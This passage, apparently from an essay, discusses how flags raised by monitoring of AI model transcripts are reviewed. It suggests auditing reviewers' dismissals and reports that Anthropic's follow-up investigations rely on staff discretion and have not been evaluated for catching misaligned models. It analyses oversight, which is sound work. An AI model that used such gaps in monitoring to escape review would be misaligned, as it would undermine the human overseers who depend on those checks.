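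A company could make reviewers record why they dismissed each flag, for instance because the quotation did not match or because the user had authorised the action. A second person could then check a random sample of the dismissals against the transcripts. The health officials in Udaipur who approved the nurses' excuses faced no such check.

Anthropic's staff have more discretion over what happens after a flag survives review. They report strange behaviour on the company's internal messaging system and consider various factors when deciding how thoroughly to investigate. They are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned models.
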